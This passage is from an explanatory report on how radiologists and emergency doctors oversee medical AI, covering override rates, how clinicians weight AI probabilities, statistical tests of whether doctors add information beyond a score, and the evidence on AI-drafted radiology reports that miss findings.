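Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and about 12% in the second, after which the rate roughly stabilised. They may have learned from patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them as carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider both explanations, and add that radiologists may have worried about liability for rejecting a correct flag. More sites also joined during this period, and the developer improved the interface.

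The same fall in rejections could accompany better or worse decisions. Suppose the AI raises 100 flags a year, and radiologists reject 30 in the first year and 12 in the second. If 15 flags each year are false alarms, the radiologists might reject all 15 along with 15 real clots in the first year, then reject 12 false alarms and no real clots in the second. Their correct decisions would rise from 85 to 97. But if 30 flags each year are false alarms, they might reject all 30 and no real clots in the first year, then reject only 12 false alarms in the second. Their correct decisions would fall from 100 to 82.

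Published accuracy figures can't show which case is closer to the truth. A review that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite gives AI tools for this task an average sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 86%. If one patient in ten had a clot, a tool with those figures would flag about 21% of scans, but the tool in this study flagged less than 11%. Its accuracy must therefore differ from the average, and the study has no independent diagnoses to measure it against.

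Getting an independent diagnosis for the most important scans might not be very difficult. Every case in which a radiologist corrected an AI error or overrode a correct AI finding is among the roughly 1,780 scans on which the two disagreed. If a panel of specialists reread only those scans, without knowing which diagnosis was the AI's, the hospital could estimate whether the radiologists' overrides raised or lowered accuracy. The panel would make some mistakes, and this method would not find clots that both the radiologist and the AI had missed.

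### Differences between radiologists

Even after five years, some radiologists rejected about half of the flags, while the median radiologist rejected almost none. Some of this spread is probably chance, because most of these radiologists read few such scans. After the AI arrived, the median was 5.4 scans a month, which would produce only about seven flags a year. The 44 radiologists with the lowest volume read 300 scans in total, which would produce less than one flag per radiologist on average, so a single decision could put a radiologist's rejection rate at 0% or 100%.

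Female radiologists rejected 11.6% of flags and male radiologists 18.0%, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Experience made no clear difference. Radiologists rejected a slightly smaller share of flags at night (15.4%) than during the day (18.5%), which is consistent with deferring more when tired, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

The software also recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's key image before signing the report. The researchers used this to divide radiologists into four groups.

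| Average share of alerts the radiologist hovered over | Agreement when the AI flagged a clot |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group relies on its own judgement instead of the AI's, while the last examines the evidence and finds reasons to reject the AI's flag. That is plausible, but the causation could also be reversed, since a radiologist who already doubts a flag has more reason to look at the image behind it. The 91% group could contain the best readers or the most deferential ones. Hovering shows at most that the evidence was on the screen, and a hospital that rewarded hovering would probably get more of it without better checks.

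### Workload, deaths and second scans

After the AI was introduced, the average radiologist read 10.4 of these scans a month, up from 5.3, while the average time from order to diagnosis barely changed (3.6 hours before and 3.7 after). Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that AI may have made the work more efficient. But demand was already growing quickly, with monthly scans rising from about 300 to 900 between 2013 and 2020. The time from order to diagnosis includes the wait for the scan, so it does not measure how long or how carefully radiologists read it.

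The study's abstract reports "no change in patient mortality", but its table shows that deaths within 30 days rose from 4.34% of patients to 5.13%. That difference is more than five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. Among the 42,028 patients scanned after the AI was introduced, the increase amounts to about 330 more deaths than the earlier rate would have produced. Deaths within a year barely changed (11.7% and 11.8%).

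The later patients may have been sicker than the earlier ones. The COVID-19 pandemic began a few months after the first sites installed the AI, and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%. With so much else changing, a before-and-after comparison can't show either that the AI caused deaths or that it was harmless.

Only 1,375 of 35,896 patients had another scan within 30 days, too few to show who was right when the radiologist and the AI disagreed. When the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not flag, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot on 54% of the second scans (about 26 of 48 patients). When the radiologist had rejected a flag, both found a clot on 31% of the second scans (about 8 of 26 patients).

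Even with more patients, a clear second scan would not prove that the first diagnosis was wrong. When the radiologist and the AI both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again on only 36% of second scans. Clots can dissolve with treatment, and new ones can form. Patients who return for a second scan within a month are also probably not typical.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate the AI's effects more rigorously. Because the sites adopted it at different times, they can compare changes at a site that had just introduced it with changes over the same months at sites that had not. They also plan to compare radiologists, since patients often get whichever one is available. If assignment is largely random, radiologists who accept most flags and those who reject many should have similar patients, and differences in the patients' later health would be evidence about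 the radiologists' decisions.

### A chest X-ray experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much weight radiologists gave an AI and how much it deserved, neither of which the lung clot records can show. Their experiment involved 227 professional radiologists and 324 past patients from Stanford. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists saw a patient's chest X-ray alone or with the patient's clinical history, probabilities from the CheXpert model, or both. For each possible finding, they moved a slider to show how likely it was and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Some radiologists read the same X-ray with and without AI, at least two weeks apart.

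The main results concern two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs (airspace opacity) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by how closely answers matched the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The results were similar under several other definitions of the right answer, though all of them relied on radiologists' opinions.

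By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a common measure of ranking, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A statistically optimal combination of the AI's and a radiologist's answers would have scored 0.88. In practice, seeing the AI's probabilities moved radiologists' answers about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average, and it made them about 4% slower. Clinical history did make them more accurate. Offering some participants a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain why the AI's probabilities failed to help.

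The gains and losses from using AI cancelled out on average. Radiologists did better with AI when it confidently predicted that a finding was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. AI also helped radiologists who were unsure themselves, but those who were already confident that nothing was there did worse with it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues explain the results with a formula for how people update their beliefs. It uses odds, so a probability of 10% is 1 to 9, or 1/9, and 50% is 1 to 1. In simplified form,

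odds after seeing the AI = (radiologist's own odds)^*d* × (strength of the AI's evidence)^*b*.

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more common its result is among patients with the condition than among those without it. If the radiologist and the AI have independent evidence, the radiologist's own opinion and the AI's evidence should each get a weight of 1. The researchers estimated that the radiologists gave their own opinion a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, which is too low.

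Giving the AI's opinion too little weight cannot alone explain why AI made some radiologists' readings worse, because a person who underweights good advice still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, when both opinions were based on the same X-ray.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and that a certain faint shadow is nine times as common in patients with it. A radiologist who sees the shadow should multiply the initial odds of 1/9 by 9, which gives 1, or a probability of 50%. Suppose the AI also reports 50%, because it has detected the same shadow and nothing else. Its report adds no information, so the right answer is still 50%. But a radiologist who treats the report as separate evidence will multiply by 9 again, because 50% is far above the usual 10%, and reach odds of 9 to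 1, or 90%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the odds are 1^0.88 × 9^0.26 = 1.77, or 64%, so giving the AI too little weight reduces the error from double counting but does not remove it.

Double counting can even push the radiologist in the wrong direction. If the radiologist's estimate is 50% and the AI reports 30% because it has more accurately rated the same shadow as less suspicious, the radiologist should lower the estimate. But 30% is well above the usual 10%, so a radiologist who treats it as new evidence will raise the estimate, to about 59% with the estimated weights. The experiment found this pattern when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%. Radiologists on average reported higher probabilities with the AI than without it, although an ideal reader would have lowered them.

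If the AI had used evidence the radiologist had not seen, such as a blood test, multiplying by 9 again could have been correct. To combine the two opinions properly, a radiologist needs to know how much of the AI's evidence is new, which a probability alone doesn't show.

### How radiologists can trust AI too little and too much

Radiologists seemed to trust AI too much in the experiments with wrong suggestions, while the radiologists in this hospital system gave it too little weight. One reason for the difference is that experiments with planted errors test only what happens when the AI is wrong, and anyone who gives its advice any weight will sometimes make an error by following it.

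The estimated weights are large enough to do this. Suppose a radiologist correctly doubts that a patient has the condition and gives it a 20% probability, but the AI wrongly gives 90%. If 10% of patients have the condition, the formula moves the radiologist's estimate to about 48%. The typical radiologist in the experiment treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a miss, which means recommending follow-up when the probability is above about 33%. The AI's error would therefore change the decision. Yet if the evidence really were independent, an ideal reader would have moved to 95%, so the radiologist gives the AI too little weight in general, even though that weight is too much in this case.

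The form of the advice may matter too. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports an experiment in which 377 Americans judged from photographs whether people were over 21, saw an AI recommendation of "over" or "under" without a probability, and could then revise their answers. They changed their minds most when the recommendation contradicted a confident opinion, and hardly at all when it confirmed one. The kind of formula that Agarwal and colleagues used predicts the largest changes for people who are unsure, and it fitted these answers worse than two alternatives. A mammography tool that suggests a category gives a similarly plain recommendation, so it might overturn confident judgements more often than a probability would. But the participants were not radiologists, and judging ages is not much like reading mammograms.

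People may also follow bad advice whatever its source. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment in which humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered accuracy whether or not it carried the AI label.

Experience could change how much weight radiologists give to AI. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study saw 50 example cases with the AI's output before they started, whereas those reading lung scans used their tool for years. The lung-scan radiologists' high rejection rate in the first year would fit an initial lack of trust, but without the true diagnoses, nobody can tell whether they later trusted the AI the right amount or too much.

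### Dividing the work

If people are this bad at combining their own judgement with an AI's, it might be better not to ask them to. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the chest X-ray study, and the physician Eric Topol proposed separating the two roles in a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*. The Radiological Society of North America's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes the three arrangements they suggest. The AI can go first, for instance by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images. The radiologist can go first and leave the AI to write the report and recommend follow-up. Or the hospital can divide up the cases, with the AI handling some, radiologists handling others and the two sharing the rest.

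Agarwal and colleagues calculated how best to divide chest X-rays for airspace opacity between radiologists and an AI, assuming that a radiologist costs $10 per patient and the AI nothing. If a missed case costs society less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's answer. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's answer with their own information, they should see it far more often, so better training could change the best division of cases.

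Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, people who double count shared evidence still benefit from AI if it relies mostly on different evidence. If the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and only a sufficiently good one helps. If the overlap is large, showing them the AI's answer is never the best choice, and the person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to decide alone instead. Improving the AI does not necessarily reduce the overlap, since a better program may still use the same X-ray.

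*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) gives a simple rule for allocating cases. The rule is to measure how often people are right when they see each level of AI confidence, then automate the cases where the AI alone is right more often. In a made-up example, an AI puts the probability that a statement is true at 95%, and people who see this figure classify such statements correctly 90% of the time. The AI should decide, because it will be right 95% of the time. If the AI's figure is 60% and people are right 70% of the time, a person should decide.

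The researchers tested the rule on fact-checking, with online participants and assessments from GPT-4o. Automating the cases where the AI was confident and giving people the rest worked best, and was about as accurate as the researchers had predicted. Showing people the AI's assessment of the remaining cases added almost nothing. They then estimated the results for a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The best arrangement would still send some cases to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide every case. This result may not carry over to medicine, where a doctor often has information about the patient that the AI lacks.

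The rule also depends on the AI's probabilities being accurate. If statements it rates 95% likely are true only 85% of the time, the system will automate cases that people would have handled better. A hospital can check this on past patients, but a new scanner or a different mix of patients can make the check out of date.

People's accuracy can change as well. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, cite an experiment in which people did better when they knew that the AI had handed them a case but did not see its prediction. Radiologists may read differently once they receive only the harder cases, as with autonomous triage of mammograms. Gao and colleagues also note that the burden of consulting a specialist varies with workload and urgency, so an allocation of cases that makes sense on a quiet morning may not work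 on a busy night.

Real scans are also harder to divide between AI and radiologists than single findings. An AI may predict with high confidence that a chest X-ray shows no airspace opacity but give an uncertain prediction about the heart, so the radiologist still has to open the image. Agarwal and colleagues calculated their allocation one finding at a time. Dividing a case into steps does not guarantee independence either. If the AI summarises the records and leaves out a previous clot, the radiologist who reads the summary has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

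The simplest way to divide the work on lung clots would be to let the AI clear every scan it does not flag. That would remove 89% of scans from the radiologists' queue, if nobody needed to check them for other diseases. They would include the 16 in every 1,000 scans on which radiologists currently diagnose a clot that the AI did not flag. If all 16 clots are real and as dangerous as other clots, leaving them untreated would cause at least three extra deaths per 1,000 scans. If none are real, 16 patients would avoid unnecessary blood thinners, which can cause bleeding. The hospital system would need to know which is closer to the truth before its radiologists could safely stop reading those scans.

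## Emergency-room bleeding: a statistical test of what doctors add to a score

The lung clot records contained no independent diagnoses, so nobody could tell whether the radiologists were right to reject the AI's findings. A hospital that records what later happens to its patients can test whether its doctors' decisions contain useful information that a score lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) developed such a test and applied it to emergency-room patients who were bleeding from the stomach or gut.

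The doctor has to decide whether to admit such a patient or send them home. Symptoms often don't reveal the cause, and the definitive examinations, which use a camera inside the stomach or bowel, are invasive and costly. According to *Comparative performance of pre- and post-endoscopic risk scores for outcome prediction*, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a formula from 2000 with nine inputs, is the tool hospitals use most to identify low-risk patients. Eight inputs add points: blood urea nitrogen, haemoglobin, blood pressure, pulse, heart failure, liver disease, black stools and fainting. The ninth, the patient's sex, affects how many points a haemoglobin level adds. The total runs from 0 to 23, and guidelines say patients with 0 or 1 can safely go home.

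### How the doctors compared with the score

Alur and colleagues used the records of 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018. They counted admission as the right decision if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. Admission was the right decision for about 42% of the patients by this definition. The table compares the doctors' decisions with simple rules that admit everyone above a certain score.

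| Decision rule | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors were less accurate than three of the four rules, which fits the older finding that formulas tend to beat experts, but they were also more cautious than those three. Compared with the doctors' decisions, admitting only patients who scored above 1 would have avoided about 50 needless admissions per 1,000 patients but sent home about four more people who needed to stay. The most accurate rule would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who needed hospital care. Admitting everyone who scored above 0, the only rule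 as cautious as the doctors, was slightly less accurate than they were. The accuracy figures therefore mostly reflect how much risk of a miss each rule allows, and don't show whether the doctors knew anything useful that the score leaves out.

### Swapping the doctors' decisions

The test starts by assuming that the doctors add nothing, which is the null hypothesis, and checks whether the data contradict it. Let *X* be the nine inputs, *Y* the outcome and *Ŷ* the doctor's decision. The null hypothesis is

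*Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*,

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". In words, for someone who already knows a patient's nine inputs, learning whether the doctor admitted the patient gives no further clue to whether the patient needed it. Alur and colleagues call their procedure ExpertTest, and it has four steps.

1. Pair up patients whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the doctors' mistakes in these pairs.
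3. Flip a coin for each pair. On heads, exchange the two patients' decisions but leave their outcomes alone. Then count the mistakes again.
4. Repeat the third step 1,000 times and see how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

If the null hypothesis is true, the real decisions are one more random shuffle and should not contain unusually few mistakes. The p value is the share of shuffles that contain no more mistakes than the real decisions.

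Suppose two patients have identical inputs. The doctors admitted one, who needed urgent treatment, and sent home the other, who recovered. Swapping the decisions would create two mistakes, a missed patient and a needless admission. If the doctors had made the opposite decisions, the swap would remove two mistakes. A swap doesn't change the number of mistakes when the two decisions or the two outcomes were the same. Any other swap adds or removes one mistake of each kind, so the result doesn't depend on how much worse a miss is than a needless admission.

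Among 1,000 pairs with identical inputs, swapping the two decisions would have made them worse in 42 pairs and better in 2. The p value was below 0.001, about the lowest that 1,000 shuffles can produce. If the doctors had been guessing, a swap in each of those 44 pairs would have been equally likely to make the decisions worse or better, and the chance of 42 or more making them worse would be about 1 in 18 billion.

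The effect is modest. Among 2,000 patients, randomly shuffled decisions would contain on average 40 more mistakes than the real ones. The doctors' ability to tell apart patients with identical inputs therefore added about 2 percentage points of accuracy.

The doctors could not have gained this advantage by combining the nine inputs better than the score does, since both patients in a pair had the same inputs. But the doctors could see exact laboratory values, which the score sorts into bands. When Alur and colleagues matched patients on the exact values, 36 swaps made the decisions worse and 6 made them better. No two patients matched perfectly, so this check is approximate, but it suggests that the bands explain little of the doctors' advantage.

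### How a less accurate doctor can know more

The Glasgow-Blatchford score does not include blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. A patient's electronic record may not list them either, but a doctor can ask the patient. Suppose a doctor rightly admits patients who take blood thinners, but also admits nearly everyone else out of caution. The needless admissions will make the doctor less accurate than the score, even though the doctor used the information about blood thinners well.

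Alur and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation where the outcome was the sum of a recorded fact, a hidden fact and random noise. The algorithm made the best possible use of the recorded fact but had no access to the hidden one. The expert saw both facts but registered only whether each was positive or negative, and did so inconsistently. The expert's average squared error was 2.67, twice the algorithm's 1.33, yet ExpertTest detected the expert's use of the hidden fact in 94% of the simulated datasets. When the researchers matched cases on both facts, so that the expert had no hidden information, the test gave a false alarm in only 3%.

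A positive result does not mean that the job needs a human, because the test can't identify what the doctors knew, and a developer could give a model some of the same information, such as a list of medications. *A Clustering-Based Machine Learning Approach for Mortality Prediction in Gastrointestinal Bleeding* describes a model with 16 inputs that ranked patients' risk of dying within 30 days better than the Glasgow-Blatchford score (0.882 against 0.768, where 0.5 is no better than guessing). Doctors who add something to the older score might add less to a model like this, and a hospital would have to run the test again to find out.

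### When the decision affects the outcome

The 42 pairs may also overstate what the doctors knew. ExpertTest assumes that the decision does not change the outcome. But urgent treatment in hospital counted as an outcome that justified admission, and a patient at home cannot receive it. Suppose two identical patients both have a small bleed that would stop by itself, and the doctor admits one of them at random. If a specialist then treats that patient, the doctor will appear in the records to have correctly picked out the one who needed hospital.

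Alur and colleagues reply that a separate specialist usually decided on treatment, and that they could see which discharged patients came back. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the specialist could treat only patients who were in the hospital, and a discharged patient might have returned to a hospital outside the system.

The difficulty is greater when the purpose of a decision is to change what happens. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to a programme at Georgia State University in which an algorithm flagged students at risk and five advisers decided how to help them. The advisers logged 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 interventions they used, such as correcting a schedule or suggesting career counselling. If an intervention works, the students who receive it will do better than similar students even if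 the advisers chose them at random. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records like these can never establish on their own that advisers used expertise to choose whom to help, so passing the test is necessary but not sufficient to show it.

Five interventions passed at the 5% significance level, and the researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly well targeted. The advisers' written comments support this, since they mention money troubles, personal circumstances and career goals, which were not in the algorithm's data. The comments are good evidence that the advisers used extra information, but not that using it helped the students.

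### Testing a reviewer against the AI's own output

To study oversight, a hospital can let *X* be the AI's output instead of its inputs. The null hypothesis is then that the reviewer's decision contains no information about the outcome beyond what is in the output. This is always true of a reviewer who only restates the AI's output, because two patients with the same output get the same decision and swapping their decisions changes nothing. When Alur and colleagues matched 1,000 pairs of patients on the Glasgow-Blatchford total alone, 36 swaps made the doctors' decisions worse and 3 made them better, so the doctors were not just repeating the score.

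Matching on the output credits reviewers both for knowing additional facts and for using the inputs better than the AI did, so it is the right choice for a hospital that wants to know whether its reviewers improve on its current system. Matching on the inputs is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a better model could replace the reviewers.

*X* must also include everything the AI displayed. Suppose the AI gives one patient a 62% risk and another 88%, but the hospital's database records both only as "flagged". A reviewer who admits patients above 80% without checking anything else would seem to have independent knowledge.

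A negative result does not prove that a reviewer narrates, because someone who overrides the AI at random would also produce one, and the sample may be too small. In Alur and colleagues' simulations with 25 pairs, the test reliably detected only experts who chose correctly between the two patients more than 75% of the time. With 150 pairs, about 60% was enough. Every simulated pair was informative, but only 44 in 1,000 were in the hospitals. The test therefore suits a whole department better than one doctor.

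### Finding the patients for whom doctors help

ExpertTest gives a single verdict on all patients together. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, returned to the bleeding patients to find out where the doctors' judgement was most useful. Exact matching did not work well for this, because 2,893 patients fell into 669 groups with identical inputs, and most groups contained only a handful of people. The researchers instead grouped patients whom the available models could not usefully tell apart. Formally, a group *S* is "α-indistinguishable" if

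|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* ∈ *S*)| ≤ α

for every model *f* in a chosen class. Cov, the covariance, measures whether the model's predictions and the outcomes rise and fall together, and α is a small number. Inside such a group the models' predictions are nearly useless. If the doctors' decisions still track the outcomes there, they contain something that the models cannot supply.

The researchers chose small decision trees, which ask at most three questions in a row, and obtained seven groups. They then tested the method on 724 patients they had held back. Adding the doctors' decisions to the predictions lowered the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that was not statistically significant.

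The doctors might still be worth consulting about some groups. For each of the seven groups, a hospital can admit everyone, discharge everyone or ask the doctor, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. One policy automatically admits everyone in the highest-risk group, 7.6% of patients, and leaves the rest to the doctors. It has the same error rates as the doctors because they had already admitted everyone in that group. Another policy consults the doctors about only one group and automates 86% of decisions. It admits 53.6% of the patients who could have gone home, compared with the doctors' 77.0%, but its sensitivity is lower, at 97.4% compared with 99.7%.

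Guidelines call for a sensitivity of at least 99%, as Alur and colleagues acknowledge. The policy also seems to have gained little from consulting the doctors about that one group. A simpler policy of admitting everyone with a score above 2 requires no doctor's judgement, and in the full set of patients it had a sensitivity of 97% and needlessly admitted 57%.

Grouping patients by what models predict also makes it possible to study images, which are almost never identical. Pairing images that are only roughly alike could make the test detect expertise that isn't there. In one simulation where the expert had no extra information, when ExpertTest had to pair all 500 cases, however different they were, it wrongly detected expertise every time.

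*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) applied the grouping method to 500 chest X-rays and eight leading models. All eight classified the same 148 images as showing a collapsed lung, so their outputs could not separate patients in that group who had the condition from those who did not. The published percentages imply that 106 of these patients had it and 42 did not, according to the majority vote of five radiologists. Three other radiologists read the same images. The table converts their results into counts, as if each radiologist's answer had replaced the models' outputs.

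| Reader | False alarms corrected (of 42) | Right answers spoiled (of 106) | Correct in total (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 0 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 107 |

All three radiologists could partly tell apart patients whom the models could not. But letting them overrule the models would have added at most one correct answer, and in one case would have lost nine. A hospital might do better to use the radiologist's opinion as one input to a probability than as the final decision.

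### Information that changes no decision

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) objects that tests like these measure the wrong thing, because a reviewer's knowledge has practical value only if it changes what someone does. Suppose that treating a sick patient is worth 5 points, leaving a healthy one alone is worth 1, and mistakes are worth 0. Treatment is then better whenever the probability of disease is above 1/6. If the AI estimates that probability at 60% and a radiologist's reading correctly lowers it to 30%, the estimate has improved but the patient still gets treatment.

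If the reading lowers the probability to 10%, not treating the patient is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 points on average, and treatment is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Shah and colleagues call the difference of 0.4 boundary regret, the loss from sticking with the AI's preferred action after learning what the human knows. They prove that the average boundary regret equals the value of consulting the human.

They tested the idea with a chest X-ray model and five radiologists, who read 500 images for five conditions. When both kinds of mistake mattered equally, the cases where a radiologist's reading improved the prediction most tended to be those where it had the most decision value (the correlation, calculated for each radiologist on each condition, averaged 0.48). When a false positive counted as five times as bad as a miss, 97.4% of the strongest disagreements between radiologist and model had no decision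 value. Doctors usually consider misses worse, and when a miss counted as five times as bad as a false positive, the share fell to 28.3%. Even then, the correlation between better predictions and decision value was close to zero, so a hospital that chose cases for its radiologists by predictive information alone could easily send them the wrong ones.

### The AI floor

All of these methods need past decisions and known outcomes. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) design workplace tests in which candidates may use an AI assistant. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, they propose measuring in advance how well a candidate could do while contributing nothing. They call this the task's "AI floor" and define it as the success rate of the best strategy that takes almost no effort or skill, such as submitting the AI's answer unchanged.

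Suppose that candidates who can do the human part of a task always pass, and that the others fall back on the AI. If *c* is the floor and *F* is the proportion who can do the human part, then

pass rate = *c* + (1 − *c*)*F*.

With a floor of 50%, a pass rate of 80% means that only 60% of candidates can do the human part. A high floor also makes each task less informative about the candidate. For candidates whose ability matches the tasks' difficulty, a test with a floor of *c* needs (1 + *c*)/(1 − *c*) times as many tasks to be as precise as a test with no floor, which is 3 times as many at a floor of 50%.

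The same formula helps explain why routine work reveals so little about a reviewer. If an AI reads scans with 99% accuracy, a reviewer who signs every reading unchanged is right 99% of the time, and with that floor the formula gives 199 times as many cases. The floor drops to zero on scans with planted errors, but a reviewer could pass a test of only such scans by rejecting everything. Peh and colleagues therefore require candidates to correct the errors and leave the right content alone. For some tasks, they also question candidates about their submitted work with the AI switched off.

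Testers can estimate the floor by running the AI on a task many times before any candidate sees it. Five failures in a row show only that the floor is probably below 45%, and testers need 29 to show that it is probably below 10%. In about 700 simulated runs, the AI overcame many of the usual ways of making a task difficult. For instance, it noticed conflicting figures and corrected the errors in a draft when it also had the source.

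Only one of 155 unchanged AI answers reached the passing standard in a later grading test, but the designers had revised their tasks against the same model until copying stopped working. In ten tasks, the submitted work alone was enough to defeat simple copying, but only three of these withstood every low-effort strategy the researchers tried. The evidence so far comes from simulated candidates, and the researchers work for the institute that is developing the test as a commercial product. The floors they measured apply to one version of one model, and testers would have to measure them again after every update.

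## AI that diagnoses and drafts reports for doctors to sign

Most of the systems described so far gave the doctor a mark, a score or a category, and the doctor still had to write the report or decide what to do. Newer systems write the whole document, such as a radiology report in full sentences or a diagnosis with a treatment plan and a message to the patient. A doctor can make this draft official by signing it, so accepting it unchanged takes less effort than any other response.

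### Drafted radiology reports

Radiologists commonly start a report from a template of normal statements, such as "No pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs), and change the ones that don't fit. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra et al., 2024) compared this with editing an AI draft. One radiologist and two residents each reported 20 chest CT scans, half from a template and half from a draft. The researchers had GPT-4 write the drafts from the scans' original reports and add one to three errors in half the cases. The median time per report was 573 seconds with a template and 435 with a draft.

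An experienced radiologist then checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors and found about 8 in the 30 reports that began as drafts and 11 in the 29 that began as templates, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper does not report what share of the planted errors the readers caught. About 15 of the 30 drafts contained at least one planted error. The readers must have corrected roughly half of these errors or more if all were serious, but they could have corrected almost none and produced the same result if most were trivial. Four of the researchers also work part-time for a company that develops AI for radiology.

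Drafts saved less time in ordinary hospital work. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied a 12-hospital American health system where some radiologists could start from an AI draft of an X-ray report. These radiologists averaged 160 seconds per report on 11,980 X-rays with drafts, compared with 189 seconds on the same number they had reported earlier without drafts. The radiologists' colleagues reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had begun as drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. The radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the reports made with drafts and 16 of the others. The study was not randomised, but radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no similar gain in speed over the same period.

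The newest evidence comes from Aidoc, which has a commercial interest in the results. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) reports preliminary results that the company announced in November 2026 for First Read, its investigational system that drafts reports on CT scans and chest X-rays. Specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 cases without knowing which reports had involved the AI. They found probably clinically important discrepancies in 2.4% of the CT reports made with the AI and 4.4% of those made without it. For chest X-rays, the figures were 3.3% and 4.8%.

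If the result holds up, 1,000 CT reports made with First Read would contain about 20 fewer important discrepancies, an improvement in quality as well as speed. But the comparison is fair only if the two sets of scans were equally difficult. The reviewers were also rating finished reports, and a report that omits a small tumour might lead a reviewer to overlook it too.

### Why omissions are hard to see

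A radiologist who edits a draft report can check each sentence against the scan, rather than searching the image first and then describing what is there. This works well for false findings. If the draft mentions fluid around the left lung, the radiologist knows where to look and can delete the sentence if there is none. Omissions, such as the cancers that the British readers' mammogram software left unmarked, are harder to catch. Finding them requires searching the whole scan, which is the step a radiologist in a hurry is most likely to cut short.

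A template also omits every abnormality, but the radiologist knows that nobody has looked at the scan yet, so "No pleural effusion" is only a placeholder. In an AI draft, the same words look like a finding. The display in the pilot study may have made this worse because it highlighted every stated abnormality, including invented ones, while an omitted abnormality left a normal sentence that looked like all the others.

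As part of the hospital study, researchers tested whether the drafts could flag an unexpected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) that needed immediate attention. Among 97,651 X-rays, the radiologists' final reports identified 33 such cases, and the system flagged 24. In the other nine, the draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax, though radiologists had described eight of these as small, suspected or uncertain. The true number of omissions could be higher, because the 33 exclude any collapsed lung that the radiologist also missed.

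Nine omissions in 97,651 X-rays is about one in 10,900. The colleagues who reviewed reports for accuracy looked at only 400 made with drafts, so they were unlikely to see even one such omission. Their review is good evidence that drafts did not make ordinary reports much worse, but it provides little evidence about rare and dangerous omissions.

Drafts can also reveal what people have missed. One patient in the study went home from the emergency department after a preliminary reading overlooked a large pneumothorax, and staff called the patient back six hours later. The system had identified the pneumothorax, but no clinician received an alert because the researchers were running the system silently.

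The amount of editing does not show how carefully someone checked a draft. Huang and colleagues counted the words that radiologists added, deleted or replaced, and divided the total by the length of the draft. The median was 0.31 for chest X-rays and 0.63 for other X-rays, so the radiologists were not signing everything unchanged. But by this measure, rewording a paragraph for style counts as dozens of edits and changing "No pneumothorax" to "Small pneumothorax" counts as one, even though only the second changes a finding and perhaps the patient's treatment. A better test would be to remove true findings from some drafts in a practice session and count how many each radiologist restores.

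### Trials of doctors with language models

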